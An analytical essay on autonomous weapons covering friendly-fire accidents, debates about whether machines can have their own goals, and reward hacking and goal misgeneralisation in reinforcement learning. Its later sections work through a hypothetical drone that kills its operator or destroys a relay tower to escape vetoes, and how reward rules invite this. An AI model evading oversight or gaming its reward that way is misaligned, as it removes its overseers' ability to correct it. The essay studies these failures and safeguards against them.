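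Hawley and *Machine Failing* disagree about whether such accidents are inevitable. Hawley calls them "normal accidents", meaning failures that are inevitable in some complex systems because their parts interact in unexpected ways. *Machine Failing* argues that much of the danger was known. Testers had already found that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had corrected the problem or included it in operators' training. The article blames a development process in which soldiers try the software only when it is too late to redesign it. This explains the Tornado accident well but the F/A-18 accident less well, since the article acknowledges that ghost tracks would have been hard to discover during development.

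### The gun at Lohatlha

On 12 October 2007, a twin-barrelled 35mm anti-aircraft gun fired on its own unit during an exercise at Lohatlha in South Africa, killing nine soldiers. Accounts differ greatly on how long it fired and why.

Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007) described a computerised gun that swung wildly and fired hundreds of shells until its magazine was empty, while an officer tried to stop it. Three days later, the newspaper's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reported the defence minister's statement to parliament that the burst had lasted an eighth of a second. The two accounts can't both be right, because firing even 200 shells in an eighth of a second would require a rate of 1,600 a second, far beyond any gun of this type.

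Soon after the accident, ITWeb reported that the armed forces were investigating a possible software glitch. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that a board of inquiry and the police later ruled out both a glitch and negligence. They blamed a mechanical failure in a part connected to the selector lever for the gun's hand motor. Technicians had finished repairing the gun immediately before the accident.

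The minister gave more detail in January 2008. According to Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, a pin had failed, the manufacturer had not disclosed an earlier failure abroad, and 10 of South Africa's 48 guns had sheared pins. The damage to other guns makes the mechanical explanation fairly persuasive, but a failed pin could explain why the gun turned without explaining why it fired. Outsiders also could not check the inquiry's full reasoning. In Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report*, an opposition politician called for the report's publication and asked why the fixed pins that limit the gun's firing area had not prevented the deaths.

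### Friendly fire since 2024

Friendly aircraft are also at risk when people decide to fire. In December 2024, according to Task & Purpose, two US Navy jets were returning from strikes in Yemen when the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook them for anti-ship missiles. One of the ship's missiles destroyed a jet, whose crew ejected, and another narrowly missed the second jet.

Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes several problems before the shooting. The air-defence plan had not gone to every unit involved, commanders had switched some strike jets to defending the fleet, and a data link had failed for about three hours that evening. It is unclear how much the link failure contributed, but, much as in 2003, people were judging returning aircraft with poor information about where their own forces were.

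CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) announced that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American fighters in March 2026, during the American war with Iran. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that investigators suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter, so the missiles may not all have come from the ground. All six people aboard the American jets survived.

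On 4 December, an American F-16 crashed after another American aircraft fired on it, according to *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026). *US Fighter Accidentally Shot Down F-16 Near Iran, Pentagon Says* (Gordon, 2026) identifies the other aircraft as a fighter. The pilot ejected safely. Two days later, the Pentagon said it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting". In ordinary use, the new term is less precise because it also covers mistakenly bombing a civilian bus.

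Neither of the 2026 incidents is known to have involved an autonomous weapon. They are a reason not to assume that a human decision will prevent friendly fire, but they don't show whether people make this mistake more or less often than automatic systems. Judging that would require comparable figures for how many friendly aircraft each had the chance to attack.

### What caused the accidents

The most common problem was misclassification. Patriot's software classified the Tornado as a missile, and people on the Gettysburg made a similar error. A speaker at the ICRC's 2016 meeting said that Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, had also misidentified friendly aircraft as possible threats.

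Confusion can also arise after a system detects an object correctly. *Machine Failing* discusses one reconstruction of the 1988 USS Vincennes disaster, in which the ship's software automatically changed the track number of an Iranian airliner. By the time the crew asked about the old number, the computer had reassigned it to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. This could explain why several people thought the airliner was descending, although the article also considers that they may have misread its distance as its altitude.

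A weapon can also work as designed in a setting its designers did not have in mind. Hawley explains that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything arriving there in a nuclear war would be hostile. Patriot uses the same approach at much lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly.

Friendly forces can be in danger even when a weapon identifies its target correctly. Israel's Trophy system protects tanks by firing small metal balls at incoming rockets. A soldier walking beside the tank could be in the path of the balls even if the radar has tracked the rocket accurately.

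Mechanical and software faults cause other accidents, such as those involving the failed pin at Lohatlha and the Tornado's transponder. In 1991, a software fault kept a Patriot system from stopping an Iraqi missile, which hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. *Machine Failing* explains that a timing error made Patriot's tracking less precise the longer its computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

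The last problem is that operators may not stop the weapon in time. Nobody aborted the missiles that hit the F/A-18. If the South African minister was right that the burst at Lohatlha lasted an eighth of a second, nobody could have stopped the gun after it started firing, because that is shorter than a person's normal reaction time.

None of these explanations requires a machine with its own aims. The British inquiry provides unusually direct evidence of this for the Tornado. A reply from the transponder would have prevented the attack, and waiting a little longer probably would have too. Software with the goal of destroying that aircraft would have attacked even after receiving a friendly code. The accidents therefore differ greatly from the 2023 story of a drone turning on its operator, although they were just as dangerous to the people involved.

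### Safeguards and their gaps

The table matches each cause with safeguards that could have made these accidents less likely.

| Cause | Possible safeguards | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong classification | Identification signals and tighter matching criteria | Friendly aircraft that can't reply, and enemy missiles outside the criteria |
| Use in an unsuitable setting | Firing zones, safe flight corridors and a different operating mode | Aircraft off their planned routes, and changes that nobody enters in the system |
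| Mechanical or software fault | Maintenance, testing and stops that block dangerous firing directions | Faults that tests don't reveal, and people in a permitted firing direction |
| Failure to stop | Launchers on standby, abort commands and physical cut-offs | Misunderstood orders, and accidents that happen too fast |

Identification signals can prove that an aircraft is friendly, but an aircraft that doesn't send the right signal isn't necessarily hostile. It may be a civilian aircraft without the right military code, or a friendly one with a broken transponder. After the Tornado's loss, the senior officer reviewing the inquiry recommended a transponder check with a control authority after take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of transponder failure. These measures would reveal more faults, but a transponder could still fail between the check and the return flight.

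Several safeguards together can be very effective if they fail independently. Suppose 1% of friendly flights have a failed transponder, 1% fly in a way that resembles a missile, and operators miss 1% of the software's mistakes. If these failures are unrelated, all three will coincide on one flight in a million, or an average of 0.04 cases in 41,000 flights.

If operators instead have no source of information besides the software and miss half of its mistakes, the expected number of accidents in 41,000 flights rises to about 2. These rates are invented, and a false track caused the F/A-18 accident, so the match with the real total is a coincidence. But the example shows why giving operators independent information can help more than adding another button.

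Firing zones can work well around a fixed site. At the ICRC meeting, an American official described C-RAM, a land-based gun system that protects bases from rockets and mortar shells. Its computer constantly updates the zones as it receives new flight data. A commander switches the system on and can stop it at any time. A speaker said there had been no reports of "collateral damage" in 11 years. That is encouraging, but C-RAM operates only for limited periods and protects a known place. An army advancing through a city would find it much harder to keep its zones up to date.

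Physical limits on a gun's movement work whether or not the weapon identifies targets correctly. The eight guns at Lohatlha stood 20 metres apart in a line facing north, so a gun that turned 90 degrees would point directly at its neighbours. Strong stops on either side could prevent this even if the software failed, but they could break, and they would also keep the gun from defending those directions. An independent cut-off that stops the gun from firing whenever it points outside its sector would add protection, provided that the same fault could not disable both the stops and the cut-off.

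Another safeguard, arming distance, mainly protects the launch crew by keeping a warhead from exploding until it has travelled a set distance from the launcher. It would not protect a friendly aircraft several kilometres away, and a half-kilogram shell of the kind used at Lohatlha could kill someone without exploding. Patriot's newer PAC-3 interceptor destroys its target by colliding with it, so delaying an explosion would do little to make a collision safe.

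Cut-offs have the opposite weakness, since stopping a weapon can expose the people it is defending. Keeping every Patriot launcher on standby would protect friendly aircraft but let ballistic missiles through. Commanders could accept that risk late in the 2003 war, when no more missiles were coming, but could not reasonably accept it during a heavy attack.

The protections used in air defence are harder to apply to drones that hunt vehicles. An equivalent of IFF would need a device on every friendly tank and a receiver on every drone, and both would have to work despite jamming. A drone could instead attack only beyond a line that friendly forces had agreed not to cross, but a unit that advanced faster than planned would enter the drone's search area. If the drone had already lost its radio link, its operators could not update the line.

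## Whether a weapon can have goals of its own

The friendly-fire accidents have ordinary explanations, but those explanations don't settle whether a weapon could ever pursue an aim nobody gave it. Some writers think it couldn't, because machines only carry out tasks that people delegate. Some computer scientists would call a machine autonomous only if it generated its own goals, which would exclude almost every weapon in service. Some philosophers worry that a sufficiently independent weapon would choose targets in ways its users couldn't foresee or fairly be held responsible for. Much of the disagreement is about who is to blame or what "autonomous" should mean, and we can't determine what a machine will do by answering either question.

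### Goals as something people delegate

Sari concludes that target selection is never fully automated, even in a genuinely autonomous weapon, because a person has already chosen the category of target. This conclusion depends on the working assumption that weapons do not define their own target sets.

*Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (Johnson and Noorman, 2014) applies a broader version of this view to everything from search engines to military drones. It argues that people remain responsible for what these machines do because people deploy them to do tasks on their behalf. Johnson and Noorman also object that "autonomy" has several technical meanings, which readers confuse with free will. Engineers may use the word for a high level of automation, or just for responding to sensors. A drone that lands on an aircraft carrier by itself is autonomous in some such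 sense, but landing is very different from deciding what to attack in a battle.

Tollon's *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?* describes a related account by the same two philosophers, in which a machine can act for someone much as a stockbroker acts for a client. A trading program picks the individual trades, within limits, but it is the client who wants to buy or sell. Johnson has argued that the intentions of designers and users together wholly determine what such a machine is for.

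This describes the Harpy well, since the instructions people load are enough to explain its behaviour. It is less convincing for machines that learn. Johnson and Noorman accept that people may be unable to control such machines directly or fully predict what they will do in a particular situation. If so, the designers' intentions explain why the machine exists and who should answer for it, but only partly explain what it will pursue.

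Unpredictability doesn't prove that a machine has a new goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes a programmer who released an experimental "worm", a program that copies itself, onto the internet. It spread much faster than the programmer expected and got out of control. The programmer didn't intend this, but the worm was still copying itself, as it was written to do.

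Tollon instead objects that "autonomous" misdescribes how people build these systems. Engineers run a system, find an error and fix it, often many times, so its abilities are a joint product of people and machine. This fairly describes the Ukrainian teams who keep retraining their drones' software. But people can take part in every round of training without knowing everything the training has produced. Tollon also expects that machines will eventually set their own goals and update their own programming, but offers this as an intuition without arguing for it.

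### Autonomy as the ability to generate goals

*A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) divides the world into objects, agents and autonomous agents. An object is anything with features and a set of things it can do. It becomes an agent when it serves a goal, which is a state of affairs it helps bring about. A coffee cup is an agent while it holds somebody's coffee, and becomes just an object again when nobody has a use for it. In this framework, the goal belongs to the person drinking the coffee, not to the cup.

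If every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain of agents would never end. Luck and d'Inverno therefore need some agents that generate their own goals from motivations, which are desires or preferences that can lead to goals. For example, greed is a motivation that might produce the goal of robbing a bank. They define an agent with motivations as autonomous, and they don't allow for degrees of autonomy.

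By this standard a mine or a Harpy is an agent but not an autonomous one. Luck and d'Inverno note that the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi also ties autonomy to motivation. In later work, Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone distinguished executive autonomy, the freedom to choose the means, from goal autonomy. A drone that plans its own route to a destination its operator has set has only executive autonomy.

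*Autonomy: A Nice Idea in Theory* contrasts the strong view of autonomy, which requires an agent to generate goals, with the weak view common in practical work, where autonomy means independence and comes in degrees. This distinction explains why engineers and philosophers can agree about everything a drone does but disagree about whether it is autonomous. Military usage nearly always follows the weak view.

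Luck and d'Inverno's own example raises a problem for the strong view. They imagine a factory robot that fits tyres to cars and has motivations of achievement, hunger and self-preservation. When its power runs low, hunger generates the goal of recharging. They count the robot as autonomous because it generates this goal in response to its surroundings. But somebody defined achievement as fitting tyres and hunger as keeping the power level up. By the same reasoning, a drone that broke off its search to save its battery would have goals of its own, and few people would find that worrying. Luck and d'Inverno also leave open how motivations produce goals, which matters most here.

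A weapon built like the robot could do more harm. Suppose an engineer gave a drone the motivation of protecting a convoy, and its software generated the goal of destroying a lorry that was approaching fast. Johnson and Noorman could still call this a delegated task, because a person supplied the motivation. Of the six decisions behind a strike, the commander would still have chosen the purpose, but the machine would have chosen the target category, since no person decided that lorries were targets. A weapon can therefore come very close to setting its own targets without having any ultimate aim of its own.

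### Weapons that nobody can answer for

Sparrow's best-known argument about autonomous weapons, from his 2007 article *Killer Robots*, is about who can be blamed for what the weapons do. As Champagne and Tonkens summarise it in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, robots that made their own decisions would be independent enough for people to disown what they did, yet too unlike people for blame or praise to mean anything. Schieman explains that Sparrow thinks it would be unjust to hold the engineers, the commanders or the machine accountable if such a robot committed a war crime. Just conduct in war requires someone to answer for unjustified killing, so Sparrow concludes that no autonomous weapon of this kind could meet the requirement.

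Schieman lists Heather Roff, a researcher in international relations and ethics, among the writers who make similar arguments. In 2014, Roff was concerned with weapons independent enough to choose targets their users could not foresee.

Johnson and Noorman reply that if there is ever a gap in responsibility, it will be because people chose to release machines without knowing how they would behave. The complexity of the technology doesn't force anyone to do that. Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which someone of high enough standing accepts responsibility for whatever the robots do.

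Wood (2026) argues that users keep control of a weapon they can't contact if they limit its targets and operations beforehand. Wood distinguishes systems that extend a user's will from systems onto which the user offloads it. Wood's example is an office thermostat that learns how warm its owner feels and adjusts the heating to match. When the owner wears a thick sweater, the thermostat cools the room, which could make a visiting colleague with a medical condition ill. Wood says the owner still controls the thermostat, and that the failure is the owner's for not thinking of the colleague.

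Wood's argument seems right for this thermostat, because it is still doing what its owner set it to do. The argument would be weaker if the thermostat had learned to keep the owner comfortable by locking the door against visitors, and kept locking it even when the weather made that unnecessary. The owner might still be to blame for buying it, but it would be odd to call locking the door an extension of the owner's will.

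None of these replies shows where a weapon's goals come from. An officer who accepts responsibility in advance for everything a weapon does is answerable even if it pursues something nobody asked for. Sparrow's argument doesn't show that weapons will generate goals either, since it assumes that they are highly independent. Tollon notes that Sparrow takes no position on whether machines can be fully autonomous.

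Tollon also describes a drone that flies itself to a location chosen by a person and kills civilians there because the location was wrong. The drone acted alone for the whole flight, but a person made the mistake. How independently a weapon acts, who is to blame for the result and where its goals came from can combine in almost any way, so an answer about one is poor evidence about the others.

### Roff's survey of existing weapons

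Roff also tried to find out what weapons could already do. Conn (2016) explains in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* that diplomats at the UN talks on autonomous weapons usually mentioned only two or three deployed examples, such as the Harpy, and that the ICRC had asked for better data. Roff used public information to build a database of 284 systems deployed by the five largest arms exporters (the United States, Russia, China, France and Germany) and made by those countries' leading manufacturers.

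Roff recorded about 20 features of each weapon, mostly as present or absent, and combined them into three indices, each a weighted sum with a maximum score of 1. Roff and Moyes's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control* lists the components of the indices in a summary from when the database held 256 systems.

| Index | Main ingredients |
|---|---|
| Self-mobility | Moving, navigating, homing in and staying in an area |
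| Self-direction | Identifying, distinguishing, ranking and acquiring targets |
| Self-determination | Deciding to engage, sharing data automatically, setting goals or planning, changing its own goals, and learning |

Most "smart" weapons scored high on self-mobility and self-direction, but Conn reports that few, if any, had capabilities in self-determination. A weapon that set goals would have scored on this third index, so the result is good evidence that weapons in service around 2016 did not set their own goals.

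A high score would have been harder to interpret. If the five ingredients had equal weight, a weapon that decided when to engage and shared data with neighbouring weapons would score 0.4 without setting any goals. The index also combines goal-setting with planning, although planning a route to a target somebody else chose is only executive autonomy. The Golden Horde bombs, which came after Roff's survey, would presumably have scored fairly high, even though they could use only preset plays.

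The sample also has gaps. The Harpy seems to fall outside the survey because it is Israeli, as would Turkey's Kargu-2. Public descriptions may omit a weapon's most advanced features or, in a sales brochure, exaggerate them. A year later, SIPRI found that target recognition software could not learn after launch, which supports Roff's result on one point. But both surveys are older than the trained networks on drones in Ukraine, so their results can't be assumed to apply to those systems.

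Roff thought the direction of development mattered more than the scores. Armed forces wanted systems that could adapt and change plans while deployed, which meant giving those systems "more things and vaguer tasks". The contest for software that turns a commander's plain-language intent into orders for drones fits that prediction well. A vague task leaves more for the machine to fill in, as with the lorry approaching the convoy, but it does not give the machine a goal of its own.

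Roff also dismissed a more dramatic fear, which the British defence ministry calls the Empty Hangar Problem, that an autonomous aircraft will leave its hangar on its own to start a war. "That's just not going to happen," Roff told Conn, because it will always be people who decide to use these systems. Roff considers the image of a human in the loop unhelpful because it distracts from what can go wrong after people make that decision.

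### Where governments put full autonomy

Some governments have defined full autonomy so that a weapon must have something like a mind of its own to qualify. British military doctrine for years reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand higher-level intent, meaning the commander's aim as well as the literal order. France separates partially autonomous weapons from fully autonomous ones, which can change their own rules of operation. In 2018 China described the weapons at issue in the UN talks as impossible to stop once started and able to evolve, learning from their surroundings and expanding their abilities beyond what people expect.

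Critics object that these definitions exclude every existing weapon. Phalanx doesn't understand why a captain wants to protect a ship, and the Harpy can't rewrite its signature library or learn during a flight. Roff's survey suggests that the same was true of nearly everything the main exporters had deployed by 2016. A government could therefore promise never to build "fully autonomous weapons" while keeping its whole arsenal and buying most of the weapons it had planned to buy.

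Governments can reply that a definition should cover the weapons people fear, and that few people fear a missile-defence gun such as Phalanx. This is reasonable if they regulate the other weapons separately. But the Patriot accidents happened without the system understanding intent or modifying itself, so a rule that covered only full autonomy in these senses would not have protected the Tornado's crew.

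The definitions are also unreliable signs that a weapon has goals of its own:

| Sign of full autonomy | Present in a Harpy? | Problem as a sign of the weapon's own goals |
|---|---|---|
| Understands intent (Britain) | No | An obedient system would also need to understand its orders |
| Changes its own rules (France) | No | Training could fix an unintended goal before launch, and the rules might never change afterwards |
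| Evolves during use (China) | No | A drone that merely got better at recognising tanks would be evolving too |

Understanding what a commander wants is nearly the opposite of having goals of one's own, yet it may be the first of these signs to appear in real weapons. Software such as Fury already builds a plan from a written prompt, though people could argue for years about whether that counts as understanding. The French standard is easier to check because engineers can inspect whether software has permission to alter its rules. However, it would not cover a network that nobody can interpret and that behaves unexpectedly while its rules stay the same.

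The Pentagon has stopped describing autonomy as self-direction. In HuffPost's *The DoD's New Moral Code*, Roff criticises it for calling "self-directed" an unhelpful definition. The department preferred to describe autonomy as a capability that helps people and machines together to accomplish "a given mission". This wording has the advantage of describing real equipment, but a given mission comes from somebody else, so a reader who accepted the wording would find it hard to ask whether a machine might pursue a different goal.

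### A test for a goal that arises within the system

A practical test for goals doesn't have to establish whether a machine understands or wants anything. Wood objects even to saying that autonomous systems make decisions, and prefers to say that they execute processes. *AI and the future of IR* argues that machines currently lack the "reflexive autonomy" that moral agency requires. Even if both are right, a weapon could still be dangerous by acting as if it had goals. *Agency from a causal perspective* uses a less demanding idea, goal-directedness, which means acting as if trying to push the world in a particular direction. A chess program is goal-directed in this sense because it acts as if it were trying to win, and an opponent who ignores this will lose whether or not the program understands anything.

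The question to ask about a weapon is then whether it pursues an outcome that no one specified, persistently and competently, across changed conditions.

A goal is a weapon's own only if no one put it there, including engineers and enemies. If an engineer leaves friendly vehicles out of a planning formula, the resulting plan may surprise the commander, but the program is still pursuing what the engineer wrote. Likewise, if an enemy tampers with the software, the program is pursuing the enemy's goal.

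Persistence means the system resumes pursuing the outcome after an interruption, and competence means it finds ways to achieve it. These two criteria exclude most malfunctions. The gun at Lohatlha turned towards its own unit, but it would not have worked its way round a wall. Changing the system's surroundings helps to exclude habits, which look purposeful only while the surroundings stay the same.

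Suppose a drone on its way to destroy a radar starts attacking jammers that its orders don't mention. Destroying the jammers may be an intermediate goal that helps it reach the radar. Testers could check by switching the jammers off or giving the drone a route that avoids them. If it then ignores them, it was attacking them to reach the radar, but if it still seeks them out, something other than the order is guiding it. Commanders should set limits in both cases, since both can be equally deadly to the jammers' crews, but the causes and remedies differ.

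A mine clearly has no goals of its own. War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* compares it to a toaster, because both run on a simple mechanical switch with no human involved after activation. A mine doesn't pursue anything, and if people walk around it, it stays where it is. It can still kill a farmer years after the war has ended, so a weapon doesn't need goals to be dangerous.

The Harpy is a closer case, because its long search for radars is persistent and fairly competent. But people specified the outcome, an attack on a radar whose signal matches its library, so the Harpy fails the test too. Even if it hit a neutral country's radar of the same model, it would be following its library and rules.

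With a learning drone, the answer depends on what it does. Imagine one whose software has learned to hunt tanks by practising in a simulator, and which keeps flying to road junctions during trials. Someone watching might say that it has become obsessed with junctions. There are at least four explanations, and testers can tell them apart:

| Explanation | What testers could do | Result that would support it |
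|---|---|---|
| A sensible search tactic, because tanks use roads | Put a tank in plain view in a field | The drone leaves the junction and attacks the tank |
| A recognition error | Check what the software labels as a tank | It labels something at the junction as a tank |
| A fixed habit | Move the junction in the simulator | The drone flies to the junction's old position |
| A learned goal of reaching junctions | Make these changes and block the usual route | The drone passes a tank it has correctly labelled and finds a new way to the junction |

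Only the last result would pass the test, and testers would need to see it repeatedly. If a drone would end up at a junction by luck in one trial out of ten, the chance of its doing so in at least eight of ten trials would be less than one in two million. That would rule out luck, but if all ten trials used the same map, it wouldn't rule out a habit. Ten trials on different maps would tell testers much more than a hundred on one map.

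Showing that a drone has no such goal is harder. If the behaviour appeared in only 1% of situations, testers who tried 100 different ones would have a 37% chance of never seeing it. They could improve their odds by focusing on the conditions least like those in training, such as a road network with no tanks. If the drone keeps learning after launch, they would also have to repeat the tests, because a clean result would apply only to the version they tested.

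## How training can produce goals that nobody specified

If a drone pursued an outcome nobody had specified, the most likely source would be reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. The recognition software on Ukraine's drones learned from labelled pictures instead. But engineers have used reinforcement learning to teach software to fly fighter jets, and AI companies use it to train large language models like those proposed for directing drone swarms.

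### Learning from rewards

DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe how the training works. The program, called an agent, receives a description of its situation and takes an action. A simulator then returns the new situation and a reward, which is a positive or negative number. The agent's policy is the rule that links each situation to an action, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total:

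r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ...

Each r is the reward at one step, and γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. People write the reward but don't specify how the agent should get it.

A simple reward often comes too rarely for an agent to learn from it. An agent that begins by moving a jet's controls at random will almost never hit an opponent, so it will almost never receive a reward given only for hits. Engineers can use reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards for useful steps such as getting behind the opponent, but DeMay and colleagues warn that this often encourages behaviour nobody intended. They began training their own agent on an easier task and moved it closer to the real dogfight each time the agent won often enough.

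### When the reward omits something

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and did not finish the course, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

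The agent had learned exactly what the reward encouraged. Google DeepMind (2020) explains that rewards along the way can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based". In such a scheme, engineers give every position a value and reward only the change in value from one position to the next. A boat that travels in a circle ends where it began, so its gains and losses cancel out (exactly, if future rewards are not discounted). Reappearing targets, by contrast, give the boat new points on every lap.

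Weapon designers could make the same mistake. If they rewarded a drone for each radar detection to encourage it to search, it might learn to fly back and forth past one radar. They would have written this unwanted goal into the reward by accident.

### When the reward is right but the goal is wrong

A second failure can occur even if the reward is exactly what the designers wanted. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

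Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in training, so the reward favored neither. Going right was probably easier to learn.

*CoinRun* (2023) reports results from a later version of the experiment, after training on 100,000 levels. An agent that ignored the coin still collected it 55.5% of the time, because the coin was often in its path. The normally trained agent collected it only 3.6 percentage points more often, possibly because it was better at surviving. The coin therefore seems to have had little influence on where the normally trained agent went.

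Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. They define it as occurring when an agent earns a low reward in the new setting and its behaviour is more probable if it is pursuing some goal than if it is following a rule that was never optimised for one. They calculated these probabilities for a simple grid world. For the video games, they proposed a likely goal based on what the agent did, and in CoinRun they ran further tests that favoured "move right" over "move to the wall".

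How much reward each agent earned helps distinguish the two failures. The boat earned a high reward while doing something its designers disliked, so the reward was at fault. The problem with the CoinRun agent was what it had learned, since it missed much of the reward. That agent also comes close to meeting the test for a goal of its own, because it competently pursued, across many unfamiliar levels, an outcome that nobody had specified.

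In another of the team's experiments, an agent earned rewards only for opening chests, each of which required a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless. Collecting keys had begun as a means of opening chests and had become a goal in itself. A drone trained in a simulator where it always had to destroy jammers before it could reach a radar might similarly learn to attack jammers that were not in its way.

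More varied training can prevent this. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find it anywhere in the level. The problem was harder to fix in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. The agent kept heading for the top right corner until the researchers varied the cheese's position over quite a large region.

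The researchers knew which feature to vary because they had deliberately kept it constant during training. Engineers who build a battlefield simulator can randomise the terrain, weather and target positions, but they may overlook something that is the same in every run, such as friendly vehicles always arriving from the south.

### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference about what sounded like a simulation. Navy Times' *Air Force officials musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) repeated his account, in which a drone earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites, and an operator had the final say over each strike. When the operator kept vetoing strikes that would have earned points, the drone killed the operator. After further training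 in which killing the operator lost it points, the drone attacked the communications tower that carried the vetoes.

There was no such simulation. On 2 June, after the story had spread on social media, an Air Force spokesperson said the service had never run one. According to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023), Hamilton admitted misspeaking and said the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible: "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to". Full Fact could not find out who had devised the thought experiment and found no evidence that the events had happened.

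The story therefore shows nothing about how any real drone has behaved. But its reasoning can be checked with some arithmetic.

Suppose a drone earns 10 points for each of ten missile sites it destroys, and the operator vetoes four of the strikes. The drone earns 60 points if it heeds the vetoes and 100 if it ignores them. The score includes no penalty for ignoring a veto, so a program that maximises the score will ignore them.

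The designers then add a 15-point penalty for each strike made despite a veto. Ignoring the vetoes now earns 100 − 4 × 15 = 40, so the drone scores higher by obeying them. Any penalty above 10 would have this effect as long as every site is worth 10. If a commander raised the value of one site to 50, the drone would gain 35 points by striking it despite a veto.

A bigger penalty would fix that, but it would leave a less obvious problem. The drone loses points only if it strikes after receiving a veto. If no vetoes arrive, it can destroy all ten sites and earn 100 points, 40 more than it earns by obeying. The penalty makes obeying a veto score higher than ignoring it, but the drone earns nothing extra for leaving the operator able to send one. The designers in the thought experiment penalised one harmful way of avoiding vetoes and failed to foresee another. They could penalise that one too,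 but they can only forbid actions that somebody has thought of.

Changing what earns points is more promising. The table compares four scoring rules when the operator objects to four of the ten strikes. In the last column, the operator's messages never reach the drone.

| Rule | Heeds the operator | Ignores the operator | Best score with no messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points per site destroyed | 60 | 100 | 100 |
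| The same, minus 15 per vetoed strike | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| The same penalty, plus 10 per veto heeded | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| 10 points per approved site destroyed, minus 15 for any other | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The third rule compensates the drone for obeying, so the drone gains nothing if the vetoes stop. But the compensation has to be exact. If the drone earned 12 points for each veto it obeyed, it would earn 108 points with four vetoes and could earn more by proposing targets that the operator was sure to refuse.

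The fourth rule is safer because silence no longer counts as permission, so the drone can earn points only while it is in contact with the operator. But the drone would be useless under jamming, and it would still earn points when the operator gave approval by mistake. A drone that learned to describe doubtful sites more confidently might score higher than one that described them accurately.

It is also unclear whether a real drone would learn to attack its operator. A reinforcement-learning agent learns from what happens in its simulator, so the simulator would have to include an operator whom the drone could attack, and the attack would have to stop the vetoes. The agent would then have to try this often enough to learn from it. A simulator built to teach flying and targeting might not represent the operator at all. A program that plans ahead could choose the attack without having tried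 it, but it would still need a model of the world in which vetoes come from operators who can be harmed.

Designers can also enforce vetoes outside the trained software. If a separate device has to arm the warhead for each strike, the drone can't earn points by ignoring a veto, whatever its reward is.

### Uncertainty about the objective

The drone in the thought experiment treats its points as a complete measure of what people want, so a veto is only an obstacle to earning more of them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) suggests building machines that are uncertain about their objective and treat a person's decision to stop them as evidence about what that objective is.

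In their model, a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a person can allow the action or switch the robot off. The robot's objective is to do whatever is best for the person, but it has incomplete information about what that is. If U is the action's value to the person, acting immediately is worth the average of U, and switching off is worth 0. A person who always chooses correctly will allow the action only if U is positive, so waiting is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0. Waiting is therefore never worth less than either alternative, and it is worth more if the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

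For example, a drone might assign a 70% probability to an object being a hostile radar, whose destruction is worth 10, and a 30% probability to it being a civilian weather radar, whose destruction is worth −20. Attacking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. Asking an operator who never makes mistakes is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average, because the operator would stop an attack on a weather radar. The drone therefore does better by its own calculation if it accepts correction.

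| Drone's confidence that the radar is hostile | Attack now | Ask an operator who is always right | Ask an operator who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 5.7 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

When the drone is 99% confident, it gains almost nothing by asking a perfect operator and does worse by asking one who is sometimes wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this implication, and give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

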